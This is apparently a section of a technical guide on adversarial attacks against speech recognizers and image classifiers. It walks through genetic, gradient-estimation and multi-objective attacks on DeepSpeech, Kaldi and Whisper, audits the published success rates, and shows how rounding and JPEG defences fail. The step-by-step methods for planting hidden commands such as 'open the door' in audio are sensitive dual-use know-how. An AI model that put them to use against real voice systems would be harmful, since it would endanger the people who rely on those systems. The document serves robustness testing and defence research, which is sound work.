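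Some target transcripts are impossible because a transcript can't have more characters than the clip has frames. A double letter also needs a blank between the two letters, so "hello" takes at least six frames. Within those limits, each extra character made Carlini and Wagner's noise about 0.1 dB louder. Silence was the easiest target, and they could make DeepSpeech return an empty transcript with noise more than 45 dB below the speech.

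### The hybrid attack on DeepSpeech, step by step

*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) extended the keyword attack to phrases. Its attack begins as a genetic search and switches to gradient estimation when the transcript nearly matches the target phrase.

1. **Create the population.** Make 100 copies of the recording. In the pseudocode they are identical, so crossover has no effect in the first generation.

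2. **Score it.** The fitness is minus the CTC loss for the target phrase. This takes 100 queries per generation.

3. **Select a breeding pool.** Keep the ten best candidates and draw parents from them with a softmax over their scores. Taori and colleagues call these ten the elite, but the pseudocode doesn't copy any of them unchanged into the next generation.

4. **Cross over.** Take about half of the child's audio samples from each parent.

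5. **Mutate.** With probability ρ, add random noise to each audio sample. A high-pass filter removes everything in the noise below 7 kHz, because people hear very high frequencies less well. At 16,000 samples per second a recording can't contain anything above 8 kHz, so the noise is left with the top eighth of the range.

6. **Update ρ.** Raise the mutation probability if the best score has hardly changed.

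7. **Switch methods.** Once the best transcript is within two edits of the target, stop breeding. An edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one character. From then on, pick 100 audio samples at random, change each one slightly on its own, and see how the loss responds. Move those samples in the direction that lowers it, and repeat.

The sizes of the population and the breeding pool come from Kamsetty, Taori and colleagues' slides for *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*. The slides also show an example with a recording of "and you know it" and the target "hello world". The transcript first shrinks to "e now", then becomes "a eloed", "elorld" and "heloworld" before it reaches the target. The search removed most of the original words before it built the new ones, which fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that silence is the easiest target.

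The attack switches because a nearly correct transcript needs a few precise changes, and random mutation over the whole recording is as likely to spoil a correct letter as to fix a wrong one. A full gradient estimate for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries per step, whereas 100 random samples take about as many queries as one generation.

#### The noise doesn't stay above 7 kHz

In the mutation step, a program should choose which audio samples receive noise before it filters the noise. The pseudocode draws and filters noise separately for each audio sample, but a filter only works on a sequence. If the program filters a whole sequence of noise first and then keeps a random subset of its values, the gaps spread the noise back over the lower frequencies.

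Crossover causes a similar leak. Even if both parents have noise only above 7 kHz, a child that takes each sample at random from one parent or the other jumps between two waveforms, and those jumps contain all frequencies. If the parents' noise is unrelated, about half of the child's noise energy is spread evenly from 0 to 8 kHz. The leak is smaller when the parents share most of their noise. The gradient phase adds more low-frequency noise, because a change to a single audio sample also contains every frequency. Filtering each candidate's total perturbation again before scoring would solve all three problems, but it would also weaken the changes the gradient phase found.

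Even with a perfect filter, the attack would be useless on some systems. Traditional telephone audio has 8,000 samples per second and carries nothing above 4 kHz, so converting the recording to that rate would remove the noise.

### Momentum mutation needs a cap

Taori and colleagues update the mutation probability after every generation with this rule, where a and b are constants:

ρ_new = a × ρ_old + b / |change in the best score|

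The first term makes the rule depend on its earlier values, and the second becomes large when the score barely moves. The reasoning is that a useful change may require several mutations together, and if mutations are rare, the first one disappears from the population before the others occur.

Nothing in the formula keeps ρ below 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.9, b = 0.001 and ρ starts at 0.01.

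| Change in best score | ρ after one generation | ρ if the change stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.009 | 10 |
| 0 | division by zero | division by zero |

If the score changes by only 0.001 in a single generation, every audio sample mutates. A longer plateau does more damage because the excess in ρ carries over into later generations. If ρ has reached 10 and the score starts to change by 1 per generation again, ρ takes 22 generations to fall below 1. Until then, every sample of every child mutates, which could easily undo the progress that ended the plateau.

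A tester should therefore set a minimum for the change that appears in the denominator and a maximum for ρ, and store the capped value for the next update. The right b also depends on the target, since CTC loss and its changes tend to be larger for longer phrases.

Another problem is that the rule uses the absolute value of the change in the best score, so a fall of 5 lowers ρ as much as a rise of 5. The score can fall because the attack doesn't preserve its best candidate. Copying that candidate into the next generation fixes this too.

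GenAttack does the opposite on a plateau, making mutations rarer and smaller. That makes sense if nearly all the children score far below the best parent, because the mutations are then too large. Raising ρ may help if the children score almost the same as the parent, because the mutations are then too small or too rare. Taori and colleagues say their rule converges faster than a constant ρ but give no figures, so the children's scores are worth logging before choosing between the two.

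### What the 35% success rate means

The test used the first 100 recordings from the test set of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech. Each recording's target phrase was two random words from the 1,000 most common in English. After 3,000 generations, or about 300,000 queries, 35% of the recordings produced exactly the target phrase. On average, the final transcript was 2.3 edits from the target.

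The attack succeeded on 22% of the recordings within the first 1,000 generations and on another 13% in the next 2,000. Taori and colleagues suggest that more iterations would raise the success rate further but also add more noise. A higher success rate is plausible because most failures were only a few edits from the target, but the rate of new successes had already fallen to less than a third of its early level.

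They also report a similarity of 89.25% between the final transcripts and the targets, and argue that a near miss can still count as a success because people and machines tolerate typing errors. This figure overstates the attack's success because it divides the number of edits by the length of the original transcript instead of the target, so a long original sentence makes a miss look smaller. For an 11-character target such as "hello world", 2.3 edits would be a similarity of 79%. Small errors can also matter a lot in commands, since "on" and "off" are only two edits apart. A tester should report exact matches, or send the transcript to the system that acts on it and count the commands it carries out.

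The reported 94.6% correlation between the original and altered recordings also suggests less noise than there is. If the noise is uncorrelated with the speech, a correlation r corresponds to a ratio of speech power to noise power of r² / (1 − r²). For r = 0.946 the ratio is 8.5, so the noise is only about 9 dB weaker than the speech. Carlini and Wagner report a similarity of over 99.9%, which corresponds to at least 27 dB by the same formula. Taori and colleagues ran no listening test of their own. Their table of average similarity scores lists the 94.6% beside the 89% from the keyword listening test, although the first is a correlation between waveforms and the second is the share of clips that people labelled correctly.

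The result is also limited because the attack ran against greedy decoding, while DeepSpeech normally uses beam search with 500 alignments. Taori and colleagues also don't report results for the genetic search or the gradient estimation by itself, though they conclude that the combination beats either method alone.

### What the attack needs from the recognizer

Computing the CTC loss requires the probability, or the logit, of every symbol in every frame. A transcript with one overall confidence score isn't enough, because the score applies to the recognizer's output, not to the phrase the attacker wants.

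Commercial services don't normally return that much. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) lists five speech-to-text services. Google and Microsoft returned a transcript and a confidence score, while Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned only a transcript, so the hybrid attack wouldn't have worked on any of them without a different fitness function. One alternative is to compare transcripts, as Khare and colleagues did in a genetic attack with several objectives.

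Someone with frame-by-frame scores usually has the whole model and can run Carlini and Wagner's attack, which succeeded on all its targets with much quieter noise. The hybrid attack makes most sense when the software running a model exposes its outputs but not its gradients, or as a check for gradient masking.

### Later attacks estimate the gradient from the start

If a few precise changes work better near the end of the search, they might also work better at the beginning. *Towards query-efficient adversarial attacks against automatic speech recognition systems* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) drops the genetic phase in its selective gradient estimation attack, which perturbs a small batch of audio samples at each step, using earlier results to help choose them. The paper reports that the attack raised the success rate on DeepSpeech from 35% to 98% with 66% fewer queries. That would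 be about 100,000 queries if the comparison is with the hybrid attack's 300,000.

The results were less impressive with independently chosen phrases. Zheng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, ran both attacks with everyday target commands such as "turn on the airplane mode". They used ten recordings from each of three collections and allowed 200,000 queries, or 100,000 for songs. Their own attack, Occam, sees only the transcript. The table gives the number of successes and the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the original audio relative to the noise, so a higher ratio means quieter noise.

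| Recordings | Hybrid genetic attack | Selective gradient estimation | Occam (transcript only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1 of 10, 23.8 dB | 4 of 10, 21.6 dB | 10 of 10, 12.9 dB |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 1 of 10, 14.7 dB | 7 of 10, 14.6 dB | 10 of 10, 11.3 dB |
| Common Voice | 1 of 10, 17.7 dB | 8 of 10, 19.1 dB | 10 of 10, 13.8 dB |

Occam starts from synthetic speech of the target command and moves towards the original recording, so it succeeds from the first query. Its perfect success rate therefore doesn't make it the strongest attack. The noise that remains is a better measure, and it was louder than with either score-based attack.

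The hybrid attack succeeded 3 times in 30, well below the 35% originally reported. Longer targets and fewer queries probably explain much of the gap. They may also explain why selective gradient estimation succeeded 19 times in 30 here but 98% of the time in its own paper. The overview table in Zheng and colleagues' paper lists selective gradient estimation at 100% with about 300,000 queries, which matches neither result. With ten recordings per collection, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between 3 and 19 successes is too large to attribute to chance.

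A larger comparison supports this. In *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on 200 two-second clips, with a limit of 300,000 queries and targets including "OK Google" and "open the door". The hybrid genetic attack usually failed, as did a particle swarm, which moves a set of candidates towards the best ones found so far. Four methods that estimate gradients succeeded, including a natural evolution strategy and selective gradient estimation. The researchers' own method, the Monte Carlo gradient sign attack, had a success rate of 98% on LibriSpeech and 99% on Common Voice.

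They explain the difference with the true gradient of the CTC loss for a two-second clip, which was almost zero for most audio samples. Only 5% of the samples had a gradient of at least 80% of the maximum. If that is typical, 100 samples picked at random for the hybrid attack's last phase include only about five of these, and the queries used on most of the others achieve little. Genetic mutation has the same problem and also adds audible noise, because it changes many samples that have no effect on the transcript.

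The Monte Carlo attack uses a search tree to find the important samples. It splits the recording's samples into eight random groups, perturbs several small subsets of each group and records how much the loss changes. It then splits the most promising group again, and continues until the groups are very small. A term in the selection rule favours groups that the search has rarely visited, so an unlucky early measurement doesn't permanently exclude a group. The attack then determines which way to move the selected samples, and adds others that have moved consistently in earlier steps.

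Most of the improvement over the hybrid attack seems to come from replacing the genetic search with gradient estimation rather than from the tree. With a limit of 50,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 79% of clips with the tree and on 71% when it picked samples at random. Even the random version had about twice the hybrid attack's published success rate, with a sixth of the queries. This ratio is only a rough guide because the clips and targets differ. The comparison may also somewhat favour the Monte Carlo attack, since its settings appear to have come from experiments on the same 200 clips.

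*SirenAttack* (2019) uses a swarm of 25 particles for up to 30 iterations, but its DeepSpeech results are white-box and also rely on gradients. They therefore don't show that population-based search alone works on sentences. Readers could easily think they do, because Zheng and colleagues list *SirenAttack* among black-box attacks with a 100% success rate on speech recognition.

Gradient estimation is therefore the better first choice for targeting whole phrases when a tester has frame-by-frame scores but no gradients. The genetic attack remains reasonable for keyword spotters, because they have few possible outputs and the attack can produce almost any of them.

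### How far this carries to recognizers of 2025 and 2026

DeepSpeech results carry over best to models that also produce a distribution over characters for each frame. Versions of wav2vec 2.0 trained with CTC do this, so a tester can use the same fitness function. The success rates and query counts still need to be measured again, because wav2vec 2.0's network is very different from DeepSpeech's.

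OpenAI's Whisper recognizer encodes the audio with one part of the network and generates the transcript with another, one token at a time, each conditional on the tokens before it. There are no alignments to add up, so CTC loss doesn't apply. The natural replacement is the sum of −log P(token) over the target phrase, with each probability conditional on the preceding target tokens. To compute it, the tester must be able to supply those tokens and read the probabilities, which requires a local copy or an unusually open interface. Even a low loss doesn't guarantee success, because a wrong first word during normal transcription can change everything after it.

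CTC models may even be harder to attack. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which a single perturbation had to force the same target on many recordings. Such perturbations worked best on a model that writes its transcript token by token and less well on a CTC model. That was a different kind of attack, and it doesn't show that Whisper is easier to fool than DeepSpeech. In fact, Whisper held up better than wav2vec 2.0 against an untargeted genetic attack that used only transcripts, in *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Reif, Bonasera and colleagues, 2025).

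Recent attack research has also moved away from evolving small changes to individual audio samples. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews black-box methods and concludes that searching over waveforms makes it hard to both explore a model's behaviour and keep the audio natural. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) instead changes speech features and rebuilds the audio from them. Using only Whisper-small as a stand-in for the target, its attack raised the word error rate of other recognizers by 26.6 points more than the best previous method. *Hearing Without Noticing?* hides commands in carefully chosen music and tests them on five commercial services and three voice assistants.

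A failed hybrid attack on a current recognizer is weak evidence that the recognizer is robust, because the same attack failed on most recordings with DeepSpeech, which gradient attacks can break every time.

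## Testing speech recognizers that return only text

When a speech recognizer returns only a transcript, edit distance is the obvious fitness measure. An untargeted attack maximizes the distance from the original transcript, and a targeted attack minimizes the distance to the target phrase. Edit distance is a whole number, so many candidates tie. The table below shows three altered copies of a recording of "turn on the light" from an untargeted attack. The tester can't see the last column.

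| Candidate | Noise | Transcript | Edits | Hidden probability of "light" / "night" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | turn on the light | 0 | 98% / 1% |
| B | 5 | turn on the light | 0 | 51% / 48% |
| C | 6 | turn on the night | 1 | 45% / 54% |

With scores, an attack would rank B far above A, because one more small mutation to B could cause an error. The two tie when the attack has only transcripts. Early in a search, all the candidates may tie this way, making selection random.

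### Getting more out of a transcript

One remedy is to compare sounds as well as letters. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023) point out in *SMACK* that "back" and "ok" are both two edits from "book", although "back" sounds much more like it. Their fitness function adds a distance between phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish words. The distance between two phonemes is small if a pronouncing dictionary often lists them as alternatives in the same word, and larger if one is a vowel and the other a consonant. This breaks ties between different transcripts, but A and B above would still tie because their transcripts are identical.

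A tester can compare two candidate noises by measuring how much louder each has to get before the transcript changes. In *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, Biolková and Nguyen (2022) fix the shape of the noise, raise its volume in steps until the text changes, then use a binary search to find the exact point. This gives a continuous number, but each candidate takes several queries instead of one. Their method trains a small neural network on these measurements to suggest better noise shapes. On 100 audiobook clips, with 5,000 queries each, the peak of the noise ended up 29 dB below the peak of the speech. A genetic attack could use the same measurement as its fitness, but only if the attack is untargeted, since most noise shapes never produce a chosen phrase at any volume.

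Occam, a targeted attack by Zheng and colleagues, avoids ties between candidates by starting from audio that already gives the target text. It then minimizes the distance from the original recording, treating that distance as infinite whenever the transcript differs from the target text. Occam makes one new candidate at a time by adding random noise and a small shift towards the original. It can discard any candidate that is farther from the original than the current best without querying the recognizer. With about 30,000 queries per clip, it succeeded every time on five commercial speech-to-text services, though the noise was only about 14 dB weaker than the audio.

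### Keeping two objectives apart

A text-only attack has to change the transcript while keeping the audio similar to the original. If it combines these goals into a single fitness score by subtracting a noise penalty, the tester has to choose the penalty weight λ in advance. Multi-objective search keeps the two measures separate and returns a set of candidates with different trade-offs. Dong and colleagues describe this as its main advantage.

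Candidates are compared by Pareto dominance, where one candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The most widely used algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues described in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002). Each generation, it pools the parents with their children and sorts the pool into fronts. The first front holds every candidate that no other dominates, the second holds those dominated only by members of the first, and so on. The algorithm then fills the next generation with whole fronts, in order, until one doesn't fit.

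Within that front, NSGA-II prefers candidates in less crowded regions. For each objective, it sorts the front by that objective's value, takes the gap between a candidate's two neighbours and divides it by the objective's full range. The sum of these scaled gaps is the candidate's crowding distance. The candidates at either end get an infinite distance, so they always rank first.

Suppose parents A, B and C have three children, D (4 edits, noise 10), E (3 edits, noise 15) and F (9 edits, noise 23). More edits and less noise are better. A dominates B, and D dominates E, so the first front is A, C, D and F, but only three of them can survive.

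| Candidate | Edits | Noise | Crowding distance | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | infinite | yes |
| C | 1 | 6 | 4/9 + 7/20 = 0.79 | no |
| D | 4 | 10 | 8/9 + 17/20 = 1.74 | yes |
| F | 9 | 23 | infinite | yes |

The example also shows two weaknesses. A and B have the same transcript, so the second objective breaks the tie, and NSGA-II keeps A because it has less noise, even though B was closer to causing an error. NSGA-II also discards C, the quietest candidate that fools the recognizer, while keeping A, which doesn't fool it. A tester should therefore store every successful candidate outside the population.

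### Fifty generations against DeepSpeech and Kaldi

In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018) applied this approach to 100 Common Voice clips. They attacked DeepSpeech and a model built with Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit. The two objectives were the edit distance between transcripts and the distance between the front-end features (MFCCs) of the original and altered audio. They tried NSGA-II and MOGA, a simpler multi-objective genetic algorithm that ranks candidates by dominance without the crowding distance.

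The attack starts with 100 noisy copies of the clip. Crossover averages the parents instead of picking each audio sample from one or the other. Each pair has three children, one an even mix and two weighted 2 to 1 towards one parent. Averaging avoids the jumps between waveforms that spread noise across all frequencies in the hybrid attack on DeepSpeech. It also makes the noise quieter. If the parents' noise is unrelated and equally loud, an even mix halves the noise power (a 3 dB drop). The children therefore score better on similarity even if they are no closer to causing a transcription error, and mutation has to restore the perturbation's strength.

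Mutation adds random noise to each audio sample with a probability of 0.005, which alters about 160 samples in a two-second clip. The best 30 of the parents and children survive to the next generation. The search stops after 50 generations, or earlier if the set of non-dominated candidates stays the same twice in a row. The paper doesn't give a query count. A full run would take about 2,300 queries if each survivor joined one pair, but survivors could join several, so the true number is probably higher.

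Deb and colleagues are a better source for reimplementing NSGA-II than Khare and colleagues, who reverse the definition of crowding distance, making it high when a candidate has many neighbours. A program that combined their definition with the usual preference for high values would keep the most crowded candidates. Their definition of dominance also omits the requirement that a candidate be strictly better on at least one objective, so two identical candidates would dominate each other.

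### How 0.5 became 980%

The main result is that the untargeted attack raised the "word error rate" by up to 980%, from 0.5 to 5.4 on DeepSpeech. The standard word error rate is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the original. Under that definition, 5.4 would mean more than five errors for every word spoken, so the transcripts would have to be several times as long as the sentences.

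The published examples do not match that. In one, "the one you are blocking" became "the money of locking", which has four errors in five words, a standard word error rate of 80%. The figures make sense if they count wrong words per clip. Khare and colleagues also describe the targeted results as a number of words away from the target, and their numbers imply clips of about five words. On that reading, the attack took DeepSpeech from about one wrong word in every two clips to about five per clip, or from roughly 10% to 108% on the standard scale.

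| Recognizer | Wrong words before | After MOGA | After NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Kaldi | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.68 |

This is still a strong attack, since hardly any of the sentence is transcribed correctly. But the percentage increase depends heavily on the starting error rate. Kaldi's increase was only 368%, partly because it made twice as many errors as DeepSpeech before the attack. The 980% is also the result for the better of the two optimizers on DeepSpeech. The other, NSGA-II, produced a 640% increase there. Neither optimizer was better on both recognizers.

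Khare and colleagues did not compare their attack with random noise, and one result suggests that this omission matters. When they played DeepSpeech the clips they had evolved against Kaldi, it got 3.6 words wrong, almost as many as when they used NSGA-II to attack DeepSpeech directly. The two recognizers may share weaknesses, or DeepSpeech may transcribe poorly with noise at that level. When they played Kaldi the clips evolved against DeepSpeech, its errors rose from 1.0 words to only 1.9.

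This kind of transfer can't replace querying on current models. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), four attacks that relied on CTC-trained recognizers left Whisper-small's error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its rate on clean audio. Neither giving the attack the correct transcript nor switching to a different CTC model helped.

### Targeted results and the hybrid attack

For the targeted attack, Khare and colleagues chose target phrases ranging from two words to one word longer than the original. On DeepSpeech, the final transcripts differed from the target by an average of 1.5 words with NSGA-II and 2.14 with MOGA. On Kaldi, the average was 3.33 words with either optimizer. The paper's text gives lower figures, 1.0 and 1.83, which don't match its table. The paper doesn't report how often the attack produced the exact phrase.

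An empty transcript is a useful baseline because its error equals the number of words in the target. If the clips had about five words and the target lengths were evenly spread, that error would average about four words. The Kaldi result is therefore only slightly better than making the recognizer output nothing, while the attack on DeepSpeech made real progress towards the target.

Khare and colleagues also ran the hybrid attack from Taori and colleagues on the same clips and targets. Its transcripts ended 5.0 words from the target, much farther than those from their own attack, even though the hybrid attack uses the recognizer's frame-by-frame scores. The unaltered clips' transcripts were only five or six words away, so the hybrid attack had brought them little closer. It may not have run long enough. Khare and colleagues don't state how many generations they gave it, and its altered clips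 had a correlation of 0.99 with the originals, compared with 0.946 after 3,000 generations in Taori and colleagues' published test. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation of 0.99 means about a sixth as much noise power. The comparison therefore doesn't show that transcripts guide an attack better than CTC loss does.

### What the listeners heard

The correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 in Khare and colleagues' own attack correspond to noise that people could well notice, about 12 to 14 dB weaker than the speech. In a test with 27 listeners, more than 80% needed little or no effort to understand the clips, and the listeners did no better than chance at telling altered clips from originals. But 27% heard ticks in the background, a sound that mutating isolated audio samples would produce.

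The listeners also typed what they heard and got an average of 1.5 words wrong. Khare and colleagues take this as evidence that people noticed no significant difference, but they don't report how many errors listeners made on unaltered clips. In sentences of about five words, 1.5 errors is a lot, and DeepSpeech made only 0.5 on the originals. Some recordings may have been unclear from the start, or the noise may have made them harder to understand.

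### Evolving the voice instead of the waveform

Two later attacks search over the settings of a speech generator instead of adding noise. Neither has a perturbation bound ε, since changing a setting can alter every audio sample. They use quality scores instead, which makes their results hard to compare with those of ordinary adversarial examples.

#### SMACK: changing the prosody

SMACK changes a recording's prosody, meaning its pitch, rhythm and loudness. Its speech generator receives the original text, the original recording and a list of numbers that control the prosody over time. A genetic algorithm evolves these lists. The best list length depends on the sentence, so an extra operator inserts or deletes numbers. The rule for how often it does so has the same form as momentum mutation and needs the same cap. The fitness combines the edit and phoneme distances with an automatic rating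 of speech quality. Once the fitness passes a threshold, the attack fixes the list length. Like the hybrid attack, it then switches to gradient estimation, but it uses random directions instead of changing one value at a time.

Yu and colleagues tested SMACK with 500 Common Voice recordings and five target phrases for each. Using only transcripts, it succeeded on 80% to 91% of targets on five recognizers, including Google's and Microsoft's. It averaged 84.9% success and 1,157 queries. Its task was easier than the one on which the hybrid attack achieved 35% with scores. Yu and colleagues made the targets by replacing some or all of the words in the original sentence, so many of the targets already shared words with it. SMACK succeeded less often when the target was further from the original. They also report that the hybrid attack needed an average of 9,620 queries on 100 of these targets,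 far below its original budget of about 300,000.

In SMACK's listening test, 168 people got 4.7% of words wrong in the attack clips and 2.2% in the originals. This is good evidence that the words stayed intelligible, although the test used only four clips of each kind.

#### GATAS: one weight per phoneme

*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* presents GATAS, an untargeted attack that alters individual phonemes. Its speech synthesizer, StyleTTS2, represents each phoneme as 512 numbers. GATAS draws a random alternative with similar statistics and mixes the two:

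new phoneme = (1 − κ) × original + κ × random alternative

The search evolves only κ, which holds one weight between 0 and 1 for each phoneme. A sentence with 30 phonemes therefore has 30 values to search over instead of 15,360. A three-second waveform has 48,000.

One objective is the share of the sentence's content words that appear in the transcript, ignoring words like "the" and "on" and treating "hike" and "hikes" as the same. The other is PESQ, an algorithm that estimates how close the speech quality is to that of a reference recording. The first objective is even coarser than edit distance. "This is a grand season for hikes on the road" has four content words, so its score can take only five values. When the recognizer transcribed "a grand season for hikes" as "a grand Caesar for Heiks", only "grand" and "road" remained, for a score of 0.5.

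A run stops early when at least half of the content words are gone and the PESQ audio-quality score is at least 3.5 on its scale from −0.5 to 4.5. The printed formula mistakenly sets a maximum instead of a minimum for the normalized quality score, so a program that followed it as printed would stop early only when the audio was badly degraded.

The experiment used the first 100 Harvard sentences, a standard set for testing speech intelligibility, and the small speech recognizer Whisper tiny. GATAS used a population of 100 for up to 100 generations, or at most 10,000 queries. A second version used the same optimizer to mix the synthesized waveform with random noise. The table also includes SMACK and projected gradient descent, which had full access to the model. Naturalness is an automatic estimate on a five-point scale, and the listeners rated technical sound quality from 1 to 5.

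| Attack | Success rate | Naturalness | Listeners' rating | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATAS | 98% | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5,067 |
| Same optimizer on waveforms | 99% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 7,039 |
| SMACK, made untargeted | 100% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 300 |
| Projected gradient descent | 100% | 4.4 | 3.7 | 200 |

The first two rows are the most informative, because they differ only in what the optimizer could change. Searching over phonemes gave far more natural audio than searching over the waveform, with 28% fewer queries. Projected gradient descent, in the last row, also changes the waveform, yet its naturalness score was nearly as high as GATAS's. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that changing a transcript through the waveform requires degrading the sound. Natural-sounding perturbations of the waveform exist, but the waveform search in the second row didn't find them. It also seems to have started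 poorly. If it drew its first weights evenly between 0 and 1, as GATAS does, its first candidates were on average half noise, whereas the waveform attacks in earlier sections start with faint noise or none.

The success rates are not very informative, because any change to the transcript counted as a success, even if the run never met the two stopping conditions. Given the mean query count, at least half of the GATAS runs must have stopped early, but the paper doesn't give the exact share. On average, GATAS changed less than 5% of the characters in the transcript, or about two in a 40-character sentence. A tester should at least ignore capitalization and punctuation when comparing transcripts, and report how many runs met both conditions.

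SMACK's poor ratings here are an unfair measure of it. The experimenters replaced its targeted fitness function with an untargeted one and gave it 300 queries, about a quarter of what it had needed on average in its own tests. They also ran it without early stopping, so it could keep distorting the audio after the transcript had changed. Despite its low query count, SMACK took about as long per sentence as GATAS (224 seconds versus 222).

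It is also uncertain how far the GATAS results extend beyond this setting. The tests used only short sentences of synthetic speech in a single voice, and larger versions of Whisper may be harder to fool. Only ten people rated the audio, with ten clips per attack.

A more basic problem is that the raters didn't write down what they heard. They judged whether the speech was clear and made sense, and "turn on the night" can sound clear. An attack that alters phonemes can change the word itself, in which case the recognizer's new transcript is correct. A tester should have several people transcribe such a clip without seeing the original sentence, and count it as a recognizer failure only if they still hear the original words.

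## Testing models with non-differentiable preprocessing or adversarial training

Many image systems alter a picture before classifying it, and researchers have proposed two such steps as defences. Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. JPEG compression splits the image into 8×8-pixel blocks, converts each block into frequencies and rounds the strength of each frequency, most coarsely for those that carry fine detail. Both can erase a small perturbation. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) tested them on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, with 3 bits per value (eight levels) and a JPEG quality of 75 out of 100.

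### Why rounding stops gradients but not attacks

Rounding pixel values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Eight levels on the 0-to-1 scale are 1/7 (0.143) apart, so a pixel value of 0.46 rounds to 0.429, and the result doesn't change to 0.571 until the value passes 0.5. Guo and colleagues regard the missing gradient as a strength because it makes the model harder to attack.

Rounding doesn't remove the adversarial examples, though. An ε of 0.05 lets the pixel reach 0.51, which changes the classifier's input by 0.143. If pixel values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, 70% of them lie within 0.05 of a threshold, so their rounded values can change by 0.143. The rounded values of the other 30% can't change. The average range is therefore 0.70 × 0.143 = 0.10, the same as without the defence, when an attack can change each pixel by −0.05 to +0.05. If the score depended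 linearly on the pixels, rounding would not weaken the attack on average.

A tester who has the model's weights can get around the missing gradient with a method that Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation. The program rounds or compresses the image as usual to compute the scores, but it computes the gradient as if this step had left the image unchanged. In the example, it takes the slope at 0.429 and applies it to the original 0.46. If the slope is positive, a few steps of 0.01 move the pixel past 0.5.

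The approximate gradients are slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps, but it still works. Guo and colleagues had reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest defences under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% and reached every target class. They used the approximation alone against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and also averaged over the randomness in randomized defences.

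The original tests overstated the strength of these defences because the attacks did not account for them. Guo and colleagues, for example, made adversarial images for a network without the defence, then transformed them before classification. *MissClick* (2026) shows the same effect in current models that read a screenshot and choose where to click. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the untargeted attack's success rate on one model from 75% to below 21%, but the attack did not account for compression. The paper says this doesn't establish robustness to an attack that does.

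Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- a gradient attack with one step beats one with many steps
- an attack without gradients beats one with gradients
- success stays below 100% even with no limit on the perturbation
- random sampling within ε, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses
- a larger ε doesn't raise the success rate.

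A model can mask gradients without showing these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objecting that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test.

### What GenAttack achieved

A genetic attack doesn't need a differentiable approximation of the rounding step, because it only compares the model's output scores. Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack against both non-differentiable preprocessing and adversarial training.

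| Defence | ε | CIFAR-10: success rate, median queries | ImageNet: success rate, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 96.5%, 804 | 100%, 11,081 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93%, 2,796 | 95%, 16,301 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.15 | 88%, 3,541 | 89%, 23,822 |

Bit-depth reduction raised the median by about half on ImageNet and more than tripled it on CIFAR-10, with little effect on the success rate. The JPEG results aren't comparable with the other two rows, because the attack could change each value three times as much, by up to 38 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. They show that JPEG compression doesn't prevent targeted attacks at that size. They don't show how well GenAttack does against JPEG at 0.05, and the larger bound suggests that it did worse there. (A third defence in the same test, total variance minimization, is also random, which requires a different fitness calculation.)

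ZOO, the gradient-estimating attack by Chen and colleagues, succeeded on 8% of ImageNet images with bit-depth reduction and on none with JPEG compression. It succeeded on only 18% without a defence, so the defences explain just part of the gap in success rate between the two attacks.

### ZOO's steps are too small

How far each attack moves the pixels between queries explains the difference better than whether the attack estimates gradients. ZOO estimates each slope by moving one value 0.0001 up and down, and if both versions round to the same level, the estimated slope is zero. Alzantot and colleagues instead say that attacks that estimate gradients can't be applied directly to non-differentiable defences. But ZOO, like GenAttack, uses only the model's outputs, so it can query a model that rounds its inputs just as easily.

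How often that happens depends on the number of levels, which the GenAttack paper leaves unclear. It says "3 bits were reduced". Removing 3 of the usual 8 bits would leave 32 levels, about 0.032 apart. But the experiment follows Guo and colleagues, who kept 3 bits. The table gives the chance of crossing a threshold under both readings, for a single value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

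| | 32 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between levels | 0.032 | 0.143 |
| ZOO's two test values, 0.0002 apart | 0.6% | 0.14% |
| Average GenAttack mutation at the start (0.01) | 31% | 7% |
| Average GenAttack mutation at its minimum range (0.004) | 12% | 3% |

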